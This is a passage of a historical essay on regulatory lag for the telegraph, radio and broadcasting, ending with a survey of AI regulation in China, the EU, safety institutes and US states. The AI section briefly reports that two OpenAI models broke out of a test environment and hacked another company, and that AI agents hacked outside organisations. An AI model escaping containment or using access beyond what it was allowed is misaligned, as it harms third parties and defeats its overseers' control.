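Every organisation that gave evidence on the question, including listeners' societies, newspapers and manufacturers, wanted a single authority. Coase attributes this agreement mainly to Reith's influence, and admits he does so because he can see no other explanation. Reith clearly shaped the committee's idea of a public service, but other interests also help explain the agreement. The Post Office had wanted one broadcaster since 1922 for its own reasons, and newspapers had reason to prefer one that carried no advertising.

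The committee reported in the spring of 1926 that the American system of "uncontrolled transmission and reception" did not suit Britain. American radio was still partly controlled at that point, because Hoover did not stop regulating it until July. British officials had been warning of American chaos for four years by then, and had built their own system before the worst of it.

The government accepted the committee's proposal for a public corporation, and created it by royal charter rather than Act of Parliament to emphasise its independence. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) took over on 1 January 1927 with a ten-year charter, Reith as director-general and five governors. Crawford's committee had insisted that the governors should not represent particular interests such as music, education or manufacturing, because they might then have divided loyalties.

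Sir William Mitchell-Thomson, by then Postmaster General, explained the finances in Hansard. The Post Office kept 12.5 per cent of the licence money to cover the cost of collection. The corporation received 90 per cent of what remained from the first million licences, 80 per cent from the second million, 70 per cent from the third and 60 per cent from any more. The Treasury kept the rest. For an expected 2.2 million licences, this worked out as follows:

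| Licences | Fees paid | After the Post Office's 12.5% | Corporation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First million | £500,000 | £437,500 | £393,750 |
| Second million | £500,000 | £437,500 | £350,000 |
| Next 200,000 | £100,000 | £87,500 | £61,250 |
| Total | £1,100,000 | £962,500 | £805,000 |

Mitchell-Thomson justified the falling share by pointing out that an extra listener cost the broadcaster almost nothing. He also thought the state deserved a payment for protecting the corporation from competition. Before taking office, the governors wrote to him of their "considerable anxiety" about whether the money would be enough, and he agreed to reconsider the terms after two years.

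### What the monopoly cost

Department stores applied for stations in 1922, and the Daily Mail proposed a joint service with Marconi. The Post Office turned them down because it would consider only manufacturers. When the Daily Express applied in 1923, officials asked how they could give one newspaper a station without giving one to all the others. The law never made the company or the corporation a monopoly. The Postmaster General could have licensed a competitor at any time after 1926, but he told the Commons he had no intention of doing so.

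Listeners who disliked the programmes had no other British station to turn to. Some complained that Reith gave the public what he thought it needed, and he wrote in reply that "few know what they want, and very few what they need." On Sundays the company broadcast only complete religious services during church hours.

The political restrictions came from the government. The corporation's licence let the Postmaster General ban any item or type of material from its broadcasts, and Mitchell-Thomson used this power from the start to impose two bans without passing a law. He barred the corporation from expressing its own opinions on public policy, arguing that five governors should not have that much influence. He also kept the company's existing ban on talks about political, religious or industrial controversy, although the Crawford Committee had recommended allowing a moderate amount if the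 corporation was strictly impartial. He said he wanted the public to discuss the question first.

The government lifted the ban on controversy in 1928 as an experiment, and never restored it. Lifting the ban did not settle who could broadcast. A speaker in Hansard (1936) recalled that the House of Commons, rather than the corporation or the Postmaster General, had decided that people with even the most unorthodox views should be able to broadcast if their opponents could reply. The corporation was independent in its daily work, but a minister had the power to silence it, and it depended on Parliament to restrain him.

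### Sharing out Europe's wavelengths

A national monopoly could not keep out foreign signals. Commercial companies eventually used stations abroad to reach British listeners. Long before that, stations in neighbouring countries were interfering with each other. The London radio convention of 1912 dealt mainly with ships. According to Wormbs (2011), in *Technology-dependent commons*, broadcasters used the wavelengths that seemed free and suited them best, usually between 300 and 500 metres. Wormbs compares the result to a cocktail party, where conversation gets harder as the room fills and everyone talks louder.

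Maurice Rambert, who ran Switzerland's first licensed broadcasting service, proposed an international meeting in 1923, and it took place in Geneva the following April. On 3 and 4 April 1925, broadcasting companies from ten European countries founded the International Broadcasting Union in Geneva. Governments were not members. Inventing Europe's *Who owns the airwaves?* describes the union as a body of broadcasting experts who wrote recommendations, with interference at the top of their agenda.

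The union's engineers drew up the first international frequency plan in 1926. *World's Air Waves*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that spring, describes two classes of station. High-power stations would each have an exclusive wavelength, while weaker stations would share the remaining wavelengths if they were far enough apart. The engineers divided the exclusive wavelengths between countries using a formula based on each country's area, population, and telegraph and telephone traffic. Area mattered because a large country needs more transmitters to reach everyone, and traffic was a rough measure of economic development. A formula also made it harder for a government to complain that the engineers had favoured a rival.

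The union could not fine a station or take away its licence. But broadcasters had the same reason to obey as American stations had in 1922, because interference between two stations spoiled both signals. Most countries also had few broadcasters, and governments licensed them, so a delegate at Geneva could often promise that the stations at home would comply. Wormbs finds that order returned within a few years.

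Governments then took over the planning, and in 1929 European telegraph and telephone administrations adopted a new wavelength plan at Prague. The text that ITU has preserved commits them to follow it as soon as possible. Two administrations could swap or change wavelengths by direct agreement if this harmed no one else, preferably after asking the union's advice. Conferences on European broadcasting followed at Lucerne in 1933 and Montreux in 1939, so a plan could not stay in use for long without revision.

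### Washington, 1927

The engineers in Geneva were dividing channels among broadcasters, but ships, aircraft, amateurs and long-distance telegraph stations also needed frequencies. The International Radiotelegraph Conference in Washington in 1927 was the first since 1912 to cover every kind of radio. Delegates divided the spectrum by type of service, at wavelengths of 30,000 metres and below. Mobile services such as ships and aircraft received 16 bands to themselves, fixed stations received 14, and the two groups shared another eight. Broadcasters received seven and shared an eighth, from 200 to 230 metres, with ships. The delegates left several long-wave bands to regional agreements.

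Gorman, in *Freedom of the Ether or the Electromagnetic Commons?*, considers the agreement a notable success at a time of political tension, and explains that each country could still license whomever it wanted as long as its stations kept to the table. The conference had made an allocation and left assignment to governments. This suited countries with very different systems. The United States could have hundreds of private stations and Britain one corporation, provided that neither put broadcasters on the wavelengths for distress calls.

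According to *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed In the 1920s*, dividing the spectrum by service rather than by country encouraged the most technically advanced operators, including American corporations, to claim wavelengths for their exclusive use, whereas a fixed share for each country would have favoured the government telegraph ministries of Europe and Japan.

### Broadcasting and propaganda

By the 1930s governments were also worried about what foreign stations said. In September 1936, 37 governments sent delegates to a League of Nations conference in Geneva to agree on rules. The League of Nations (1936) published the result as the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*. The convention's members promised to stop broadcasts from their territory that:

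- incited people in any country to acts that threatened the internal order or security of a member;
- incited war against another member;
- harmed international understanding through statements that the broadcasters knew, or should have known, were false.

Members also had to correct false statements and check news about international relations, especially in a crisis. They had to write these duties into their broadcasters' charters and licences. Disputes that diplomats could not settle would go to arbitration or an international court.

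The League of Nations' *Final Act* (1936) shows that Germany, Japan and the United States did not take part. Italy sent a delegation that included an official from its Ministry of Press and Propaganda, but withdrew on 22 September, the day before the signing. Its withdrawal letter gave no reason and wished the convention well. Italy was in dispute with the League at the time over its conquest of Ethiopia. Hungary did not sign either, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936).

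Some signatories were already preparing for the convention to fail. Belgium reserved any right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts. Spain, by then in a civil war, reserved the right to stop propaganda by all possible means if the convention's procedure was too slow. The Soviet Union declared that the convention created no formal obligations between countries without diplomatic relations, and did not ratify it until the 1980s.

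The convention needed six members to take effect. The UN Treaty Collection's *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* lists when each country joined. The first six were Australia, India, Britain, Denmark, New Zealand and South Africa, all but Denmark part of the British Empire. The convention came into force on 2 April 1938 and had 20 members, not counting colonies, when war broke out in September 1939. They included France, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries. Thirteen other countries signed the convention but never ratified it.

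In July 1937 a member of Parliament, Reginald Fletcher, asked whether the convention would stop Britain from answering propaganda by countries outside it. Viscount Cranborne, who had signed for Britain, replied that the main duties applied only between members, that broadcasts in foreign languages were still allowed, and that the convention prohibited false statements of fact but not propaganda (Hansard, 1937). The convention therefore gave Britain little protection, since the broadcasts that worried Fletcher came from countries that had not joined it.

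The frequency plans had worked because a station that broke them usually harmed itself. But a government that sent hostile propaganda abroad lost nothing by it, and could jam any reply to keep its own population from hearing it. Britain did not rely on the convention for protection. In January 1938, three months before the convention came into force, the BBC began broadcasting in Arabic, its first foreign-language service, partly to counter Italian broadcasts to the Middle East.

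## How long the gaps were and what closed them

The table below dates ten cases from the three technologies. National laws appear under the year of enactment and treaties under the year they took effect, because a treaty binds nobody until then. The last column gives the shortest and longest gaps, in years, between each case's possible start and end dates. A negative number means the rule came before the start date.

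| Case | First public service | Mass growth | First recognised harm | First binding rule | Working regulator | Settled regime | Shortest and longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, France | 1851 | – | – | 1837 | 1851 | 1851 | −14 to 0 |
| Telegraph, Britain | 1845 | 1850 | 1856 | 1863 | 1870 | 1870 | 7 to 25 |
| Telegraph, United States | 1844 | 1847 | 1866 | 1866 | 1910 | 1910 | 0 to 66 |
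| Telegraph across European frontiers | 1849 | – | 1851 | 1849 | none | 1866 | −2 to 17 |
| Submarine cables | 1851 | – | 1850 | 1888 | none | 1888 | 37 to 38 |
| Wireless at sea, Britain | 1897 | – | 1903 | 1904 | 1904 | 1904 | 1 to 7 |
| Wireless at sea, treaties | 1897 | – | 1903 | 1908 | none | 1913 | 5 to 16 |
| Wireless, United States | 1897 | 1902 | 1906 | 1910 | 1912 | 1912 | 4 to 15 |
| Broadcasting, United States | 1920 | 1922 | 1922 | 1927 | 1928 | 1934 | 5 to 14 |
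| Broadcasting, Britain | 1922 | 1923 | 1920 | 1904 | 1904 | 1927 | −19 to 7 |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. The wireless rows start with the founding of Marconi's company, which is not quite the start of a public service. The company was British, so the American gap starts with an event abroad. The first harm counted in American telegraphy is Western Union's monopoly of 1866, and counting the companies' territorial cartel of 1857 instead would add nine years. The treaties had no regulator of their own, so their settled regime is the treaty as national administrations applied it.

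The ten-year test for a settled regime also gives some odd results. The American wireless regime of 1912 passes because it lasted 14 years, although officials knew from its first months that they probably could not refuse a licence. The Federal Radio Commission fails because Congress replaced it after seven years, even though Congress kept the commission's rules. Judging by the rules rather than the agency would move the settlement date from 1934 back to 1927 or 1928.

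### American radio: fifteen years or 120 days

American radio shows how far the answer depends on the choice of dates.

| Start | End | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Marconi's company, 1897 | Radio Act, 1912 | 15 years |
| Marconi's company, 1897 | Wireless Ship Act, 1910 | 13 years |
| First regular broadcasting station, 2 November 1920 | Radio Act signed, 23 February 1927 | Just over 6 years |
| Zenith ruling, 16 April 1926 | Radio Act signed, 23 February 1927 | 10 months |
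| Titanic sinks, 15 April 1912 | Radio Act signed, 13 August 1912 | 120 days |
| Titanic sinks, 15 April 1912 | Radio Act takes effect, 13 December 1912 | 242 days |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 15-year figure includes the years when there was hardly any American wireless to regulate, and it leaves out the Ship Act. The 120 days measure how long Congress took to finish work it had already begun, since a Senate subcommittee had reported a licensing bill before the disaster. The Zenith ruling ended five years of informal regulation, so the ten months measure how long Congress took to replace a system that had failed. Congress was not sitting for about five of those months.

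Two pages from the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, an American government laboratory, give starting dates for American radio regulation that are two years apart. *June 1910* describes the Ship Act of that year as the first American law to regulate radio, while *Federal Regulation of U.S. Airwaves Begins* calls the 1912 Act the first federal regulation of all radio transmissions. Both statements can be true, because the Ship Act applied only to certain ships.

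### What the published counts leave out

In August 2023 the New York Times compared how long the United States had taken to regulate earlier technologies. VideoAge International, a television trade magazine, repeats the figures from the newspaper's chart: four years for nuclear energy, five for television, 20 for radio and 60 for railroads. The magazine does not give the dates behind them.

The Times's figure of 20 years for radio cannot end with the Act of 1912, because it would then start in 1892. Marconi first received a message over two miles in 1896, according to the chronology in Maclauren's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*. If the count ends with the commission of 1927, it starts around 1907, when Lee de Forest applied for a patent on the triode, an early vacuum tube, 13 years before regular broadcasting. The Times may have used other dates or rounded its figure, but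 the 20 years probably run from the age of wireless telegraphy to a law written mainly for broadcasting. Such a count skips the laws of 1910 and 1912. A handout on media regulation by the American Historical Association (2024) also skips them, going from a telephone settlement in 1911 straight to the Radio Act of 1927.

Television's five-year gap is not comparable with radio's 20-year gap, because the FCC already had the power to license stations when television began. The British Post Office likewise already had that power when broadcasting began, so Britain's gap for broadcasting is negative on some measures.

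The length of the railroad gap depends on which kind of rule is counted. According to TRANSCEND Media Service's *In AI Regulation Coverage, Media Let US Lawmakers off the Hook* (2023), the Times emphasised that Congress took more than 50 years to control railroad prices. According to the American Historical Association, federal subsidies came first, then economic regulation, and then safety regulation, which began with an Act of 1893.

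A first law may also do very little. Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, lists them among regulations that failed to prevent harm. The gap is 33 years longer if measured to the 1871 law rather than the 1838 one.

The TRANSCEND article, first published on the site of the media-criticism group FAIR, also disputes the usual explanation for such delays. It argues that setting a price for rail freight requires little knowledge of how a locomotive works, and suggests that Congress was slow because it favoured the companies. The history of the telegraph partly supports this, since members of Congress knew the case against private control from the 1840s. But they also doubted that a public telegraph could pay for itself, and later they could point to the losses on Britain's.

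### Did faster technologies wait longer?

The time from first service to first binding rule shrank from 22 years for the telegraph to 13 for wireless and a little over six for broadcasting. The time to a settled regime also shrank, from 66 years to 15 and then 14. This counts against the idea that law falls further behind as technology speeds up, because broadcasting spread much faster than the telegraph had. A quarter of American households had a radio set within seven years of the first regular station, while few Americans ever sent a telegram.

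The order reverses if the gaps are measured from the first recognised harm. Congress passed the Telegraph Act within months of Western Union gaining its monopoly, but took four years to act on wireless and five on broadcasting. So the American record can support the view that Congress got faster or that it got slower, depending on the starting point.

The claim is stronger if the delay is measured in users instead of years. By early 1927 the country had more than 700 stations and nearly seven million households with radio sets, and a new regulator had to fit its rules around them. Even a short delay can leave a government with a large industry to regulate.

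Broadcasting reached Britain two years after it reached the United States. Britain used much the same equipment but already had a stronger licensing law, which explains the difference between the two countries' gaps better than the speed of the technology does.

Ogburn's idea of cultural lag fits some cases. He named slow legislatures as one cause of delay, and the congressional calendar did delay American laws. The session that first took up the Republic bill ended before Congress could pass it, and the summer recess of 1926 held up two radio bills that had each passed one house. He also blamed delay on nobody having thought of a suitable rule, but that was rarely the cause here. Delegates at Berlin, for example, wrote down the interconnection rule three years before a treaty contained it.

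Ogburn also thought that passing a law before a technology arrived would require a very high degree of planning, but this fits the French and British cases less well. France in 1837 was protecting a network of signal towers, and Britain in 1904 wanted powers over wireless telegraphy. Both laws covered the next invention by accident, because their wording was broad.

Submarine cables are a counterexample to Collingridge's dilemma because the harm was known before there was a regular service that could become entrenched. The Marconi dispute fits the dilemma only slightly better. The refusals were well known early on, but waiting made them more expensive to end because the British government had promised the company compensation.

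The best evidence for Collingridge comes from American broadcasting. In 1925 Hoover could not easily widen the broadcast band because most home sets could not tune to the extra frequencies. That would have been a much smaller obstacle three years earlier, when perhaps a tenth as many sets were in use. Even here, the interference problem was already known, and action was hard because so many people had bought radios in the meantime.

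### Eight triggers

Eight kinds of event or pressure came before the rules. The third column lists what governments already had to work with, and the last lists cases where the same pressure produced no rules, at least for some years.

| Trigger | Rules that followed | What already existed | Where it had no such effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for interconnection | European telegraph treaties, 1849–65; Berlin radio treaty, 1906 | Postal treaties; the 1903 protocol | American telegraph, where the 1866 Act let Western Union refuse rivals' messages |
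| Mutual interference | American Radio Acts, 1912 and 1927; European wavelength plans, 1926 and 1929 | Draft bills; a union of broadcasters | United States, 1902–11 and 1922–25 |
| Threatened exclusion from a treaty | Senate approval of the Berlin treaty, 1912 | The treaty, in committee since 1908 | The telegraph union, which the United States did without |
| Disaster | Ship Act, 1910; its amendment and the Radio Act, 1912; safety convention, 1914 | No bill in January 1909; several by April 1912 | The Republic, which led to no rules on interference |
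| Complaints by organised users | British telegraph purchase, 1868–70 | The Post Office | American telegraph, from 1866 |
| Incumbents asking for rules | Ship Act, 1910; Radio Act, 1927 | Bills in Congress | Hoover's conferences, 1922–24 |
| A court removing authority | Radio Act, 1927 | Bills that had passed each house | The Intercity ruling, 1923 |
| Fear of concentrated power | Telegraph Act, 1866; Berlin treaty, 1906; Radio Act, 1927 | Committee reports; the 1903 protocol; bills | American telegraph after 1866 |

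User complaints look like the weakest cause in this comparison. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder, 2002) dates the American movement for a government telegraph from 1866 to about 1920. That movement never won a lasting takeover, whereas the British campaign won in twelve years. Both countries had unhappy business customers and a post office that wanted to run the telegraph, so neither factor can explain the difference. Newspapers probably explain more of it, because they sided with the reformers in Britain and often with the telegraph company in America.

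Western Union also argued back. Its 1869 pamphlet, *The Proposed Union of the Telegraph and Postal Systems*, printed official European statistics and answered the charge that it was indifferent to public convenience. In December 1873 its president, William Orton, published *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*, in which he called the department's statements about the company "erroneous, unjust and personal". The British companies had less reason to keep resisting, because Parliament was offering them twenty years' profits.

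The need to interconnect prompted agreement when those who had to agree would lose by refusing, as the telegraph states would have. Marconi's company would not have lost by refusing, so pressure had to come from outside it. Howeth attributes the American delegation's success at Berlin to its unusual freedom, since its government neither ran a telegraph service nor had contracts with a wireless company. The Senate, where companies had more influence, then ignored the result for five years.

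Interference gave everyone a reason to want order, but it could continue for years without leading to a law. American stations often settled interference problems among themselves, which made a statute seem less urgent. In Europe, the same motive was enough to produce a working wavelength plan.

The evidence that exclusion can close a gap is strong, though it comes from one case. The Senate committee reopened the Berlin treaty within months of the United States losing its invitation to the London conference, and Howeth quotes the Electrical World's remark that the country had become "an outcast among the nations". The 1910 elections had also changed the Senate, so the withdrawn invitation may not have been the only cause. Exclusion also has to harm the excluded country to work. The United States had stayed out of the telegraph union for decades, probably because its private companies could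 still do business with the members.

Congress responded differently to the two court rulings because Hoover's circumstances had changed. It did nothing after the Intercity ruling in 1923, when he could still choose wavelengths and had spare frequencies to offer. By the time Congress passed a law in the winter after the 1926 Zenith ruling, he could no longer choose wavelengths and had no spare frequencies left.

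Established companies tended to get rules that suited them. The wireless companies expected the Ship Act to increase their sales. Even the steamship companies, which had to buy the equipment and feared that suppliers would combine to raise prices, got some protection. Howeth records that Senator Frye's version of the bill let a shipowner escape a penalty by proving that suppliers had done this.

Fear of concentrated power was present in almost every American case, including those where nothing happened for decades, so it is a poor guide to timing. It had more effect on the content of the rules, such as the purchase option of 1866 and the ban on owning frequencies in 1927.

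In most of the successful cases, someone had already written a bill, negotiated a treaty or set up an office that could take on the work when the trigger arrived. The Republic disaster is the main exception. Howeth finds no sign that anyone would have introduced a radio bill in that short session without the disaster, and members of Congress introduced three within two weeks of it. The resulting Act passed 17 months after the disaster and covered much less than the laws of 1912.

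This pattern rests on very few cases, and they are not independent of each other. British nationalisation was a model for American reformers, the telegraph union was a model for radio negotiators, and the American broadcasting boom frightened British officials into choosing a single company. Several triggers also often arrived together. In 1926 the triggers in American broadcasting were interference, a court defeat, broadcasters' requests for a law, listeners' complaints and fears of monopoly, and nobody can say how Congress would have acted if one of them had been missing.

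The table is also limited to technologies that governments eventually regulated, so it would omit one that faced all these pressures but was never regulated. Looking for failures within each case corrects some of this bias, but the failures found are mostly delays before an eventual success.

### What larger studies say about disasters

Researchers have larger samples for disasters than for the other triggers. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a common view among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. In this view, a dramatic event angers the public, whose outcry pushes politicians to act. The rival "capture" view is that industries obtain regulation to serve themselves. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, quote Carpenter and Sin's complaint that scholars accept the crisis view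 so widely that it "remains virtually unexamined".

As counterexamples, Balleisen and colleagues cite mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which perhaps led to no significant change in regulation, and the acid rain programme of 1990, which arrived without a crisis. Their case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes cannot show how often disasters lead to rules, because the group deliberately chose cases where some change had typically followed. Wiener, one of the same group, stresses the conditions before the event in his conference slides *Recalibrating Risk* (2014), and suggests that a disaster may cause more outrage in a safer society because it is more surprising.

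Votes in Congress are a more direct test. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) compares how House members voted on 15 bills that followed Love Canal, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill with their other environmental votes in the same year. It uses 380 measures from 1973 to 2002. On average, members were less likely to take the pro-environment side on the bills tied to a disaster. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become more pro-environment on those bills.

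Kahn's explanation is that a disaster strengthens campaigners, who then write more ambitious bills and lose moderate votes. The bills could still pass, and the study does not find that disasters reduced regulation. According to a university summary, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Love Canal led to the largest expansion of regulation and the other four disasters led to fairly minor ones. Kahn thinks regulation is least likely to grow where there are few polluters or where fines already work. The 1912 radio bill may have avoided losing moderate votes because Congress made mostly minor changes to it, which gave moderates little new to object to.

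The link between disasters and policy change is weaker still across countries. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers 85 countries whose governments scored their own progress on 22 disaster-preparedness activities from 1 to 5. It compares the change in scores between 2007–11 and 2011–15 with the number and severity of floods, storms and other events in the earlier period, relative to each country's past. Neither the number nor the severity of events was generally associated with better policy. Policy scores barely moved in Australia, where deaths were nearly three times the long-run average, or in Canada, where deaths were less than half the average.

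Governments in the study assessed their own work, and a national average could hide a law that a single flood had caused. The study also concerns general preparedness, not rules for an industry. It gives more reason to doubt that any given disaster will lead to reform than to doubt the effects of the Titanic's sinking.

When a disaster does lead to rules, they need not address its cause. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes mad cow disease. The disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but European opposition to those crops rose sharply in the following years, and national bans became a lasting moratorium. Congress may have done something similar in 1912, when it took a further 100 metres of wavelength from amateurs despite having little evidence that they were to blame. The list also describes the Three Mile Island accident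 as reinforcing nuclear safety rules that were already getting stricter.

The American drug law of 1938 closely parallels the Radio Act of 1912. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* describes the Food and Drug Administration's role in regulating new medicines as "born out of tragedy". But the agency had been asking for a stronger law since Franklin Roosevelt's election, according to the FDA's *1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*. Carpenter and Sin's sources include Senate hearings on a bill from December 1933, and more hearings in 1934 and 1935. The bill's supporters had worked on it for four years before the poisonings, and Congress passed a law the year after the deaths.

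## How governments have responded to AI since 2022

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge amount of text and can then write and answer questions. One date can mark both the first public service and the start of mass growth, which came within weeks. For the earlier technologies, the two were usually one to five years apart.

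The date of the first recognised harm depends on the kind of harm. The European Union proposed a law on biased and intrusive uses of AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Other harms came later. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) calls this the first documented case of its kind. European law had already required companies to assess such risks for almost a year, so the European gap is negative if measured from that incident.

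### Faster than radio

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports how many Americans aged 18 to 64 use it. The table compares those figures with the radio estimates, counting radio from the first regular broadcasting station in November 1920 and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT.

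| Technology | Date | Time since start | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1925 | About 5 years | 1 in 10 households had a set |
| Radio | 1927 | 6 to 7 years | 1 in 4 households had a set |
| Radio | 1930 | Over 9 years | 40% of households had a set |
| Generative AI | August 2024 | 21 months | 44.6% of adults under 65 used it |
| Generative AI | August 2025 | 33 months | 54.6% of adults under 65 used it |

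The two measures differ because one counts households and the other counts people. Counting people for both makes the difference larger. In early 1927, the radio audience of twenty million was about one in six Americans, including children.

The comparison overstates AI's adoption relative to radio's in other ways. A family had to buy or build a radio set before it could listen, whereas most people already owned a phone or computer that could run ChatGPT, and the basic version was free. The speed of AI's adoption therefore partly reflects decades of spending on devices that people bought for other reasons. A household with a radio probably used it for hours a week, while the AI survey includes occasional users.

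Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The Census Bureau's business survey found that 3.7 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2023, and 9.7 per cent in August 2025. By the end of 2026 more than a billion people were using AI.

American legislators acted sooner on AI than on broadcasting, but more people were already using AI when they did. About a quarter of households had a radio when Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, whereas more than half of working-age adults were using generative AI in September 2025, when California passed the first American law on the most capable models.

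### China: rules for services open to the public

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet there, and two ministries issued provisions on "deep synthesis". The provisions mainly covered faked faces and voices but also applied to software that generates text. Their broad wording gave officials some power over the next invention, as the wording of Britain's wireless Act of 1904 had done.

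The same regulator and six other bodies then wrote rules for generative AI. They published a draft in April 2023 and issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and keep out content the state forbids. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The authorities can order a company to correct a fault or suspend its service.

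These rules are binding, and the regulator that issued them was already supervising internet companies. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services, so it is a working regulator for chatbots and similar products. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, including a company that uses its own model only internally.

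### The European Union: an early law that starts late

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its AI Act in 2021. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages.

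| Date | What applies | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 26 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 32 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling AI content | 44 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 48 |
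| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications (originally August 2026) | 60 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) | 68 |

The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission's guidance lists four such risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.

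The last two dates in the table are later than the Act first set because preparations fell behind. Companies that follow an official European standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI, but they missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The first finished standard came out in October 2026. Each national government also had to name a single point of contact for enforcement by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

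In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, cites late standards and slow national preparations as reasons. The regulation records votes on 16 and 29 June 2026 and a signature on 8 July, although the Parliamentary Research Service dates its adoption to 29 May. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the high-risk rules would have applied. The postponement took eight months, compared with about three years to pass the Act.

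The amending law was partly a retreat, but it also added the ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an information site's guide, is therefore not quite right to state that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

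In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the amendment left those demands in place. People who support the demands could also object to the delay, because job and loan applicants assessed by such software must wait 16 months longer for protection.

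### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while member states enforce most of the others. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, get access to models and evaluate them, and order a company to fix a problem or take a model off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

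The office has been short of staff and information. The Next Web reports that the unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Mythos, made by the American company Anthropic. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU learned of the July hacking incident "from a corporate blog".

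The office used its new powers quickly. On 24 August it sent model makers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser for testing models. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

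The AI Office started with more legal power than the Federal Radio Commission's staff could have used in 1927, but it was similarly short of people. The radio commission could hear for itself which stations were interfering, while the AI Office depends much more on what companies disclose.

### Safety institutes

The AI safety institutes have expert staff and access to models but no power to make rules. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, about 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and others followed. The institutes test models, mostly by agreement with the companies, and develop methods that others can use. They cannot fine a company, demand access to a model or stop a release.

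Voluntary access has sometimes worked better than legal power. While the AI Office was struggling to examine Mythos, Britain's institute had tested a version of it by April 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). But a company can withdraw cooperation, and a government can change an institute's purpose without passing a law. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Neither meets the definition of a working regulator, because neither has binding rules to apply.

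### California, New York and Illinois

States enacted the first American laws aimed at frontier developers. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

| Law | Enacted | Months after ChatGPT | In force | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
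| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 34 | January 2026 | 37 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 37 | January 2027 | 49 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 43 or 44 | January 2027 | 49 |

California's duties for frontier developers became enforceable seven months before Europe's, although the EU had proposed its law more than four years before California passed one.

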